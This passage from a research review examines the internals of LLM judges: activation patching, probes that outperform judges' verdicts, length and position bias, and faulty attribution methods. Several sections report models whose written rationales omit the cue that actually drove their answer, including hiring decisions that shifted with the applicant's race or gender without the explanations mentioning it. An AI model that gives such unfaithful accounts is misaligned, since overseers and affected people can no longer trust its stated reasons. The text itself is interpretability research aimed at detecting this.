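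The effects of attention were more informative. For preposition errors, they spread over the next two or three tokens in layers 0 to 10, as expected if the judge was checking the grammar of the phrase. For errors in names and numbers, they stayed at the changed token and appeared in the middle layers. The judge may have been comparing these tokens with the article, which comes earlier in the prompt, but the study did not patch the article's tokens to confirm this. For several other errors, attention within the window had little effect.

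### From the error to the rating

In Themis, information about the error reached the last token mainly through attention in layers 13 to 15. Some attention layer had to carry it there, so the finding is the depth. The MLPs had most of their effect later. Their average effect at the last token was 0.010 per layer before layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 on, with the largest effect in the final layer. In Prometheus, the attention effects were more spread out, covering layers 14 to 17, 19 to 21, and 29 to 30, and the last MLP pushed against the rating for the correct summary.

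Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens to find the layer at which the rating becomes readable. The probability of the five rating tokens was almost zero until about layer 22, then rose steeply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. They say that the decision "crystallizes" at this point, but part of the rise may come from the model becoming more likely to output any digit. As with any logit lens reading, the judge may also have computed the rating in an earlier layer. The next section compares these layers with those at which a patch flips a pairwise verdict.

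By the final layer, the lens shows both models giving their lowest ratings to swapped names and antonyms. Themis rated these errors 2, wrong tenses 4 and the rest 3. Prometheus rated them 1 and most other errors 4.

The researchers set each of the 1,024 heads in each model to zero in turn while the judge read the corrupted summary. In Themis, 30.2% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times as many as an even spread would give. Removing some of these heads moved the rating back towards the one for the correct summary, and removing others moved it further away. Vasava and Jiang's claim that this narrow band implements the verdict seems too strong, since about 70% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in other layers, and most of the MLPs' effect came in later layers. In Prometheus the band was wider, with 39.9% of such heads in layers 10 to 15, about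 twice the share expected from an even spread.

### What training a judge adds

Themis is Llama-3-8B with further training for evaluation, so Vasava and Jiang could repeat the tracing on the base model. The base model changed its rating in only about 39% of pairs, but in those pairs the process looked much the same. Attention brought the information to the last token around layer 13, and the rating abruptly became readable at layer 28, compared with layer 26 in Themis. The clearest difference was in the MLPs before layer 15, whose average effect at the last token was 0.056 in the base model and 0.010 in Themis.

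The researchers conclude that training refined an existing process instead of building a new one. They also report that the later MLPs had about the same effect in both models, at 0.131 and 0.125. The figure for Themis appears to cover only swapped names, since the average over all eight errors was 0.151, so training may have strengthened the later layers somewhat too. The broadly similar effects suggest that these layers are part of a general process for answering questions about a text. Asking the base model a control question unrelated to quality, such as how many people the summary names, would test this.

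The depths were nearly the same on another dataset, which consists of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The rating again became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, but Prometheus's attention peaked one layer later, at layer 16.

### Planted errors as a test of rationales

Researchers can check whether a rationale mentions a planted error. The original and altered summaries differ only in that error, so if the rating falls, the error caused the fall. If placing a flood in the wrong city lowers a summary's rating from 5 to 2, a faithful rationale for the 2 should name the city. A rationale that cites only missing detail is unfaithful, even if the summary does lack detail, because the same detail was missing when the rating was 5. GPT-4o listed the words it had changed, so a program could do much of the checking.

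For the patches at the error, the study included only pairs in which the expected rating shifted by at least 0.05 points. Only about 25% to 40% of readability errors and 50% to 70% of accuracy errors met this low threshold. The excluded pairs would be useful for testing whether a judge's rationale cites errors that hardly affected its score. Without them, the study's account of the layers describes how a judge processes errors that it penalises, but not why it overlooks others.

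Comparing the two ratings is enough to identify the cause without patching. Patching would allow a further experiment with judges that write a rationale after rating. A researcher could leave the error in the text but restore the last token's activations, so that the judge still gives the higher rating. If the rationale then described the summary as accurate, it would be based on the rating rather than the text.

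Neither judge wrote a rationale in this study because the prompts required them to print only a number. Prometheus needed five worked examples to do so reliably. A judge that writes its reasons first could compute the rating differently, using what it wrote about the error.

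## What the activations of fifty judges contain and what their verdicts say

Feldhus and colleagues found that a judge's expected rating usually agreed with people better than its printed digit did, so printing only the digit discarded some information. Other researchers have tried to measure how much more information a judge's activations contain.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave models two texts with the reply already filled in, once naming "Choice 1" as the better text and once naming "Choice 2". They subtracted one run's final-token activations from the other's, which cancels what the two prompts share. A logistic regression trained on these differences agreed with human labels better than the models' own answers did, in four model families with up to 123 billion parameters.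 Even the first principal component of the differences, which can be found without labels, did better than the models' answers in all but one test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a similar gap in small models, which generate text poorly but whose activations contain rich information about quality.

For pointwise scores, *Beyond the Surface* applies the logit lens to every layer and combines the results:

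$$s^* = \sum_{s} s\,P(s), \qquad P = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_\ell\right)$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the logits of the possible scores at layer $\ell$, and the weights $w_\ell$ come from a small set of human scores. Averaged over three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning, combining layers raised the rank correlation with human scores from the printed score's 0.264 to 0.352 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.519 to 0.570 for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of such a gain can come from replacing the printed score with the expected score. On one benchmark, InternLM3-8B's correlation rose from 0.423 to 0.515 when the researchers took the expected score from the last layer alone, and to 0.545 when they added the other layers. For Mistral-7B, the expected score alone slightly lowered the correlation, and the whole gain came from adding the other layers. Combining layers also sometimes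 did better than written reasoning. On the same benchmark, reasoning before the score raised the correlation of Llama-3.1-8B's printed score from 0.334 to 0.429, while combining layers without reasoning gave 0.477.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct. They wanted the estimates to be calibrated, so that verdicts given a 70% chance of being correct are correct 70% of the time. For Llama 70B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.131 when the judge stated its own confidence and 0.025 with the probe. On JudgeBench, which the probe had not seen in training, the gap was 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.077 for the probe. On RewardBench, the probe did worse (0.067, against 0.045 for stated confidence) because the judge was right so often that its high stated confidence was nearly justified.

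A well-calibrated probe may still be unable to find a judge's errors. If a judge is right on 60% of pairs, a probe that outputs 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which verdicts to check. On JudgeBench, the probes separated correct from incorrect verdicts with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. For most judges, this was at most two points better than stated confidence. The judges stated their confidence before the verdict, so the probes may have relied partly on that statement.

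### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied the gap between activations and verdicts on a much larger scale, with 50 judges from 21 model families. Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels in 48.3% of cases. When they averaged each judge's logits over both orders of the answers, agreement fell to 45.6%, and 72% of the judges were below chance. On the easier part of LLMBar, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

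Removing position bias lowers accuracy because position bias had been hiding part of the length bias. Suppose a judge's logits favour the first answer by 2 and the longer answer by 0.5, and the longer answer is wrong. In a single run, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so it is right half the time. Averaging over both orders cancels the preference for the first position, so the judge always picks the longer, wrong answer.

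The researchers then trained two small probes per judge on human labels and tested them on held-out pairs. The first, a lens probe, takes one number from each layer, measuring how strongly the logit lens favours one answer there. For a judge with 40 layers, it learns only 40 weights and a constant, and it reached 75.8% accuracy. The second compresses the residual stream to 48 numbers, learns a weight for each, and reached 84.6%. For every judge, the lens probe agreed with the human labels more often than the judge's own verdicts did.

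These comparisons favour the probes because only the probes learned from human labels for this benchmark. Without those labels, predictions from the activations were no better than the verdicts. The lens gave the wrong answer at every depth on these pairs, and averaging its readings over all layers gave 46.1%. A classifier can learn to predict the human label from information in the activations, but the judges therefore do not reach a correct verdict in a middle layer and then overturn it in the last layers.

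### How much of this is length

The simplest information of this kind is length. On adversarial LLMBar, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right in 79.9% of cases, more often than the lens probe. A probe could score well by detecting which answer is shorter, since a judge's activations certainly contain information about length.

To rule this out, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the answers, including length, position, formatting and certain kinds of wording. They used linear regression to predict the probe's inputs from these features, then trained the probe only on what the regression could not predict. As a further control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

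| Probe | Accuracy as trained | Surface features removed | Surface features removed, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, one number per layer | 0.758 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Residual stream | 0.846 | 0.686 | 0.507 |

The accuracy that remains is well above chance, and the probe beat its shuffled version for all 50 judges.

However, linear regression can leave some length information in the activations. On this benchmark, the label depends mostly on which answer is longer rather than by how much. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 when the first answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, whether the difference is 10 words or 500. A regression on the number of words can't predict this value exactly, so part of it remains and still helps the probe. A second control addresses this by using a subset of pairs balanced for length, on which the probe scored 0.684 and the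 averaged verdict 0.482. Because the two controls have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the activations contain something about the better answer besides length.

The length rule therefore does not fully explain the result. It also works only because the benchmark's designers made the more attractive answer the worse one, and one must look at the labels to learn that shorter answers win. On JudgeBench, a classifier that uses only length is right in 52% of cases. But length alone does account here for most of the gap between chance and the headline figure of 0.846, so 0.686 is the better estimate of what the activations add.

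Even that figure may not reflect the judge's own assessment of the answers. A model that reads a question and an answer will represent whether the answer fits the question, even when it isn't asked to judge. Training the same probe on activations recorded while the model only reads the two answers would help separate general comprehension from evaluation.

### When reading the activations helps

The researchers repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks. The table gives mean accuracy over the 50 judges, and the length column shows how well a classifier does using only the answers' lengths.

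| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, orders averaged | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
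| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the single verdict on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 12 points. The gain is positive in all 21 model families, so it does not come from a few unusual judges. But the probe uses both orders, so it is fairer to compare it with the averaged verdict. The probe's average gain is then 7 points, and on the last four benchmarks the two differ by at most 2 points, so anyone judging similar material can run both orders and skip the probe.

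The gain over the single verdict tends to be larger where length predicts the label better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Only about 0.5% of the possible orderings of the eight benchmarks would give a correlation this strong. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and the figures in the table also give 0.90 for the gain over the averaged verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore suggest first measuring how well length predicts the label on a small labelled sample, and reading the activations only if length alone is right in about 75% of cases or more.

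Part of this correlation is expected, because the gains were measured before the surface features were removed, and a probe that can detect length will score well wherever length predicts the label. The correlation is a sound guide to when a trained probe will beat the verdict, but it is weaker evidence that judges' activations on those benchmarks contain more information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

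The probes also transfer badly. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse than the verdict, and probes that had not seen a benchmark beat the verdict on only one of the eight. A direction that represented quality in general should transfer better. Maiya and colleagues had more success with probes they trained without labels. On news summaries, such a probe scored about the same whichever of five other datasets it was trained on, including short stories and questions about the order of events. When they trained probes with labels, the directions from different datasets were nearly unrelated. Human labels may therefore push a probe towards whatever distinguishes the winning answers in one dataset.

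On JudgeBench, probes for the better answer barely beat guessing, but *Will the Judge Flip?* predicted position flips with an AUROC of up to 0.85. Activations can apparently show that a verdict is fragile even when they don't show which answer is right.

Where the probe does help, its confidence is also a better guide to which verdicts to trust. Mukherjee and Sitaram sorted pairs by confidence and measured accuracy as they dropped the least confident ones. On LLMBar, the average accuracy over all cut-offs was 0.822 with the probe's confidence and 0.431 with the judge's logit difference, so the judges were wrong most often when they were most confident. On JudgeBench the two were about equal, at 0.555 and 0.567.

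Labels can also be used to train the judge itself. With 256 human labels, lightweight fine-tuning of four judges reached an average of 72.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the probe and 55.0% for the original verdicts. On LLMBar, fine-tuning reached 88.1%, the probe 77.4% and the original verdicts 43.7%. The probe's clearest advantage is that it leaves the judge unchanged. In another comparison, a probe beat a fully fine-tuned judge with 24 billion parameters by 75.3% to 65.9%, but the researchers used default settings for the fine-tuning and do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

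### The result for rubric scoring

If the gap arises because length or position biases the judge's comparison, it should disappear when the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two benchmarks in Indian languages where people had scored answers against a rubric. The table shows the mean correlation with 80 human scores per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judges | Printed score | Best layer | Trained probe |
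|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The activations gave no advantage, as predicted on the view that the output already expresses what the judge has computed. But this is a poor test of that prediction, because the printed scores had no relation to the human ones. The table would look the same if every method had failed, and noisy labels or having only 80 answers could equally cause such a failure. Judges sometimes do better on such material. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks and found that on subjective rubrics they reached 58% to 66% of the agreement between humans.

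The null result also seems to contradict *Beyond the Surface*, which found clear gains from middle layers in pointwise scoring. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that the settings differ in four ways: pairwise or pointwise judging, adversarial or ordinary material, a trained probe or a combination of layers without training, and what the method reads out. The first two differences do not explain the conflict, because the null result also covers pointwise scoring of ordinary answers. The third explains little, because the better version of the method in *Beyond the Surface* learns its weights from human scores, and the null result covers single layers as well as probes. A floor effect on the two Indian benchmarks is a simpler explanation. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), corrections learned from a frozen judge's activations brought the judge's ratings closer to the distribution of human ratings,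 which is another reason to doubt that the null result holds for pointwise scoring in general.

More broadly, they argue that reading the activations helps whenever the error enters at the output stage, and that poorly calibrated probabilities for the score tokens are another such error. This fits InternLM3-8B, where the expected score accounted for most of the gain. But the general rule is hard to refute, because any gain from the activations could be taken as evidence of an output error. The prediction about length is more useful because a researcher can check it before training a probe.

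### Where a patch changes the verdict

After reading activations, the researchers intervened in 41 of the judges. For each pair, they ran the judge with the answers in both orders and copied the residual stream at the verdict token from one run into the other, at one of ten depths. They counted the patch as successful at a depth if it changed the printed verdict in more than half of the 8 to 12 pairs tested. The patch first succeeded at a median fractional depth of 0.58 across judges, or about layer 19 in a 32-layer model. The logit lens first matched the final verdict at a median of 0.91, or about layer 29. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch first succeeded at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first matched the verdict.

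The two figures are compatible. At layer 19, the stream might contain the information that the first answer ignores part of the question, and later layers might turn this into the letter "B". That would explain why copying the stream at layer 19 changes the verdict even though the lens finds no letter there. The depth of 0.58 therefore marks where enough information has reached the verdict token to determine the letter. It does not mark a moment of decision, and Mukherjee and Sitaram say that the decision may form gradually over several layers.

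With only ten depths, the estimate could also easily be off by a tenth of the network. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, both runs produce the same letter, so copying activations from one run to the other is unlikely to change it. The measurement therefore mostly describes pairs on which the judge is consistent.

Vasava and Jiang saw a similar delay in Themis, which rates single summaries. Attention brought information about an error to the last token at around 0.45 of the network's depth, but the rating could be read with the lens only from about 0.84. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that in rubric scoring, patches change the output only later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of depth. A single answer has no second order to copy from, so they used different kinds of patch for pairwise and rubric scoring, which may partly explain the contrast between the two formats.

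### Removing position heads and the length direction

The attention-head ablation described earlier cut the judges' position bias by between a third and just over half. Removing heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%, so the effect extended beyond the pairs used to select them. Other heads or the MLPs presumably produce the remaining bias, as expected if position information enters through every layer's attention mask and position encoding.

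The researchers trained a probe to predict answer length from the residual stream, then removed the subspace the probe found. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11. The negative value suggests that the edit slightly overcorrected, leaving a weak preference for shorter answers.

Removing the preference for length did not change the judges' agreement with human labels. If the verdict combined a sound assessment of quality with a stronger preference for length, removing that preference should have let the quality assessment decide, and agreement should have risen wherever length had misled the judge. The length bias therefore does not seem to be what keeps the information found by the probes from affecting the verdict.

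The same kind of edit works better in some reward models. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer correct answers to mathematics problems over incorrect ones, both when the correct answer is concise (171 words on average) and when it is verbose (477 words). An older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong answer. Removing one direction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. The researchers had computed this direction from pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one verbose, so it probably contained little information about correctness. A direction that predicts length across ordinary answers may also reflect content, which tends to differ between longer and shorter answers.

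### Why attribution points to the wrong components

Removing components one at a time is slow, so researchers often use direct logit attribution instead. It takes the vector $o_c$ that a component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the verdict token and measures how far this vector points towards one letter:

$$\text{DLA}_c = o_c \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembedding vectors for "A" and "B". Because the residual stream is a sum, these shares add up to the whole logit difference, apart from a rescaling step. The method therefore appears to explain the verdict completely.

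Attribution is complete only as a list of what each component adds directly to the final sum. For example, removing a head in layer 18 might lower the logit difference by 1. Of that drop, 0.18 occurs because the head's own output no longer reaches the unembedding matrix, and 0.82 occurs because MLPs in later layers read the head's output and add less without it. Attribution assigns 0.18 to the head and 0.82 to the later MLPs, even though the MLPs would not have added their share without the head, so a researcher who ranked components by attribution would look for the cause in the wrong layers.

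Direct shares understate a component's effect even more when it acts at an earlier token. If a head marks a mistake while the judge processes answer B, its output can reach the verdict token only through attention in later layers. The head's direct share of the verdict is therefore zero, even if the verdict depends heavily on it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared attribution with the effect of removing components in 41 judges. The two rankings correlated at only 0.31, and the correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution was highest at layer 30, and the effect of removal was highest at layer 18. In a separate analysis, 82% of the effect reached the verdict indirectly, through later components, which explains the difference. More of it went through MLPs than through attention. Scalar reward models gave almost the same correlation, 0.32. An earlier analysis of those models had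 given about 0.97, but a check with random heads showed that this figure was an artefact.

Removal is also an imperfect standard. If a judge has components that can compensate for one another, like those Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2, removing one understates what it does in a normal run. This would explain some of the disagreement between removal and attribution.

The figure of 0.31 also doesn't apply to every method called attribution. The edge scores that Feldhus and colleagues used rely on gradients, which pass through all the later layers and so include indirect effects. The errors in these scores, which Zhang and Wang measured, have a different source.

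### Whether the judges use what the probes find

None of these experiments shows that a judge relies on the preference information in its activations. The patches and ablations changed verdicts, but the researchers selected which activations to edit based on their effect on the verdict or their relation to position and length, not because a probe had found human preferences there. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore avoid saying that a judge "knows" the better answer.

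Some of their results are even evidence against the idea that the information a probe reads also determines the verdict. Across judges, the depth at which a patch flips the verdict hardly predicts how much a judge gains from a probe (a correlation of 0.06), whereas one might expect the two to be related if the idea were right. The edit that removed length bias without improving agreement is also evidence against it.

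Maiya and colleagues tested directly whether models use the probe's direction when judging. They removed the direction from the last token's activations after every layer while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models compared answers from MT-Bench. The models' F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and 0.03, which the researchers regard as evidence that the models don't use the direction.

The test leaves two possible explanations open. First, the probe was trained on activations from a token that already named a choice, while the judge forms its verdict one token earlier. The direction may therefore represent whether a stated choice is right, which could differ from what the judge uses to make one. Second, as with any ablation, the model may also encode the same information elsewhere. A stronger test would train the probe at the verdict token, remove every direction from which a new probe could still recover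 the preference, and check whether the judge then loses accuracy on pairs it had judged correctly. It would also remove the same number of random directions for comparison, since removing that many could harm the judge for other reasons.

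## Comparing what drives the verdict inside with what the rationale names

A researcher who knows what drives a judge's verdicts still has to check whether the rationales name it. For a single cue, this means determining whether the cue drove each verdict and whether that verdict's rationale names it.

### Counting verdicts in four cells

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers labelled "new" and "old" and writes a rationale for each verdict. The numbers here are invented.

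| | Rationale names the label | Rationale does not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label drove the verdict | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Label did not drive the verdict | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The rationale mentions the label in 6 of the 60 verdicts that depended on it (10%). It mentions the label at the same rate when the label made no difference, so a reader can't tell from a mention whether the label influenced the verdict.

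The totals alone would not show this. They would be the same if all 20 mentions fell in the top row, but then every mention would correctly identify a verdict that depended on the label. The label studies report acknowledgement rates and verdict shifts, which correspond roughly to these totals. The totals determine the cell counts only in special cases, such as when no rationale mentions the label.

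To fill in the rows, a researcher must also decide how much influence counts as having "driven" the verdict. They could include only verdicts that change when the label is removed, or also those in which the probability of "A" moves by more than some threshold.

No published study of judges appears to have filled in this table from internal evidence. The label studies collected rationales but no activations, and most studies of activations had the judge print only a letter or a number. *Will the Judge Flip?* collected both rationales and activations but did not check what the reasoning mentioned, and its probe only predicts flips, so it cannot fill in the rows.

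Tapwal and colleagues measure a cue's effects on the verdict and on the explanation separately, using outputs alone. They call a judge cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

where $r$ is the verdict, $e$ the explanation, $X$ the texts, $C$ the cue, and $\phi$ some measurable property of the explanation. They propose this as a practical substitute for faithfulness, but the second condition can penalise honesty. If $\phi$ records whether the explanation names the label, a judge that follows the label and admits it violates both conditions. A judge that follows the label and never mentions it violates only the first.

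*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) comes closest to filling in part of the table using activations, though it studies models that answer multiple-choice questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three open-weight models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. The hint had driven the answer if a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and had made no difference if the model chose that option either way. They used a keyword filter to discard responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, which leaves only the column for rationales that don't mention it.

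A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning separated the two kinds of answer better than GPT-5-nano, a small model given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The probe's advantage was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. The labels came from running each question without the hint, so the probe predicts the result of a test on inputs and outputs, which is not independent evidence of what caused the answer. It may work by detecting whether the hinted option is the one the model would have chosen anyway, which is often the correct one.

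### Around the rationale or through it

When the judge writes its rationale before the verdict, a cue such as a "new" label on answer A can influence the verdict directly or by slanting the rationale. In the second case, the label might lead the judge to write that A is more complete, which then makes a verdict for A more likely.

A researcher can separate the routes by keeping the original rationale and changing only the cue. The judge writes a rationale under the original labels. The researcher then swaps the labels in the prompt, appends the same rationale, and reads the probability of "A" at the verdict. Doing this with rationales written under both label assignments gives four probabilities. The values here are again invented.

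| Labels in the prompt | Rationale written under the original labels | Rationale written under the swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In an ordinary swap test, the probability of "A" falls by 0.30, from 0.80 to 0.50. With the original rationale kept, it falls by only 0.08, to 0.72. The other 0.22 of the drop is due to the change in the rationale's text.

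A study can also measure the text's share directly by keeping the original labels and pasting in the other rationale. The probability then falls by 0.15, from 0.80 to 0.65. This drop is less than 0.22 because the slanted text has less effect when the labels in the prompt still favour A. Both figures are valid, so a careful study would report both.

The pasted rationale has the same words but different activations, since each of its tokens can attend to the swapped labels. The 0.08 therefore includes every effect of the labels except those that come through the rationale's wording. A single rationale may also be unusual, so the researcher should average over several.

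Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the direct version with models that answered multiple-choice questions. They compared prompts without a hint, $x$, and with one, $x_h$, along with the reasoning each produced, $c$ and $c_h$. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, they averaged

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{through the text} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

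A hint that attributed an answer to a Stanford professor had an effect through the reasoning text that was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not name the hint. The direct effect was larger than the effect through the text on two datasets for Gemma-3-4B, but smaller on two for Llama-3-8B.

The kind of hint also mattered. When a metadata tag stated the answer outright, the hint's direct effect on the model's answer was generally larger than its effect through the text the model wrote. The effect through the text was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option, as they had marked the correct options in worked examples. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the text written under the metadata hint even lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

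Researchers could apply this method without access to a judge's activations, as long as they can supply the rationale and read the verdict's probabilities. But the rationale must not state the verdict. If it ends with "so answer A is better", the judge will almost certainly print "A" regardless of the labels, and the text will appear to account for the whole effect.

### When the verdict is settled

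Judges tend to settle on a verdict in their reasoning before they print it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that write out their reasoning and then state whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. In 279 responses from one judge, every printed verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the judge commits to a verdict in its reasoning and the verdict token only transcribes it.

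This shows that the commitment comes before the verdict token, but not that it comes before the reasoning. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the depth at which a patch changes a judge's letter, but that can't show this either, because it describes the order of events within the computation of one token.

A researcher can instead read the model's leaning after every sentence of its reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of how language models reason about legal questions, defines the commitment step as

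$$t^* = \min\{\, i : \ell_j = \ell_n \text{ for all } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n \,\}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the answer the model favours after sentence $j$, and $n$ is the last sentence. If a model favours "violation" after sentences 1 and 2, "no violation" after sentence 3, and "violation" from sentence 4 to the end, its commitment step is 4. A judge whose commitment step came before its first reason would have written all of its reasons after settling on the verdict.

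No study appears to have probed a judge for its verdict before the rationale begins. In models that answer questions, a probe can often predict the final answer that early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. It averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages as a probe. The probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging the plausibility of statements about sports. For logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88.

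A model can still abandon an answer that is readable early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed the text. But when they substituted reasoning that led to the opposite conclusion, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

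The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction while the models reasoned. This flipped answers more often than random directions of the same size did, and the reasoning then sometimes contained invented facts. One model that had called a sports statement implausible now called it plausible, on the grounds that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. A judge influenced by a label might produce either kind of text, but a reader who did not check the facts would notice a problem only in the second kind. Because the researchers steered at every token of the reasoning, the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but it does not show that the model's state before the reasoning had already fixed the answer.

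Larger models show the same dependence on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early three methods could identify the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: a probe on the activations, a prompt that cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, and another model that read the reasoning so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the model reading the text improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

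Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative. That may go too far, because reasoning that confirms a correct first guess could still have caught a wrong one.

An early leaning can also differ from the final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine the activations just before the recommendation in 22 responses. It answered "walk" for 15 of them, including 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" 17% of the time. The evidence is thin because it comes from one question and the second model's answers depended heavily on how Jo phrased the query.

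If judging works the same way, early commitment should be most common in pairs where one answer is obviously better, and the rationale should matter more in close ones. Some evidence from judges suggests that writing the rationale affects the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, many judges gave less consistent verdicts when the prompt forbade a rationale. On the harder of two sets of comparisons, this degraded Qwen3-30B's results by 52%, while a few of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. If the judges that became less consistent had always settled their verdicts before writing, forbidding the rationale would not have had this effect.

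### Hiring decisions with silent reasoning

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studies hiring decisions. It is the closest work outside answer judging that both edits activations and examines reasoning that doesn't mention a cause of the decision. The researchers had models decide whether to interview job applicants, using versions of each résumé that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled race and gender. With a bare prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

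The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the explanations of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review them. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity. In one example, the explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that 20 years of experience and leadership made her worth interviewing. The explanation for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was that his mostly government and military experience might not place him in the top tier. The same concern appeared in the explanation for Williams.

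To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open-weight models. They averaged activations over prompts for each group, took the rescaled difference as a direction $u$ of length 1, and moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The researchers edited the models' internal directions for race and gender at every layer and token. The remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of short artificial scenarios, so they were not fitted to the decisions the edit was meant to correct. The edit also reduced bias when only the name of a college hinted at the applicant's race. These results are fairly strong evidence that the models' decisions depended on the information they encoded about race and gender.

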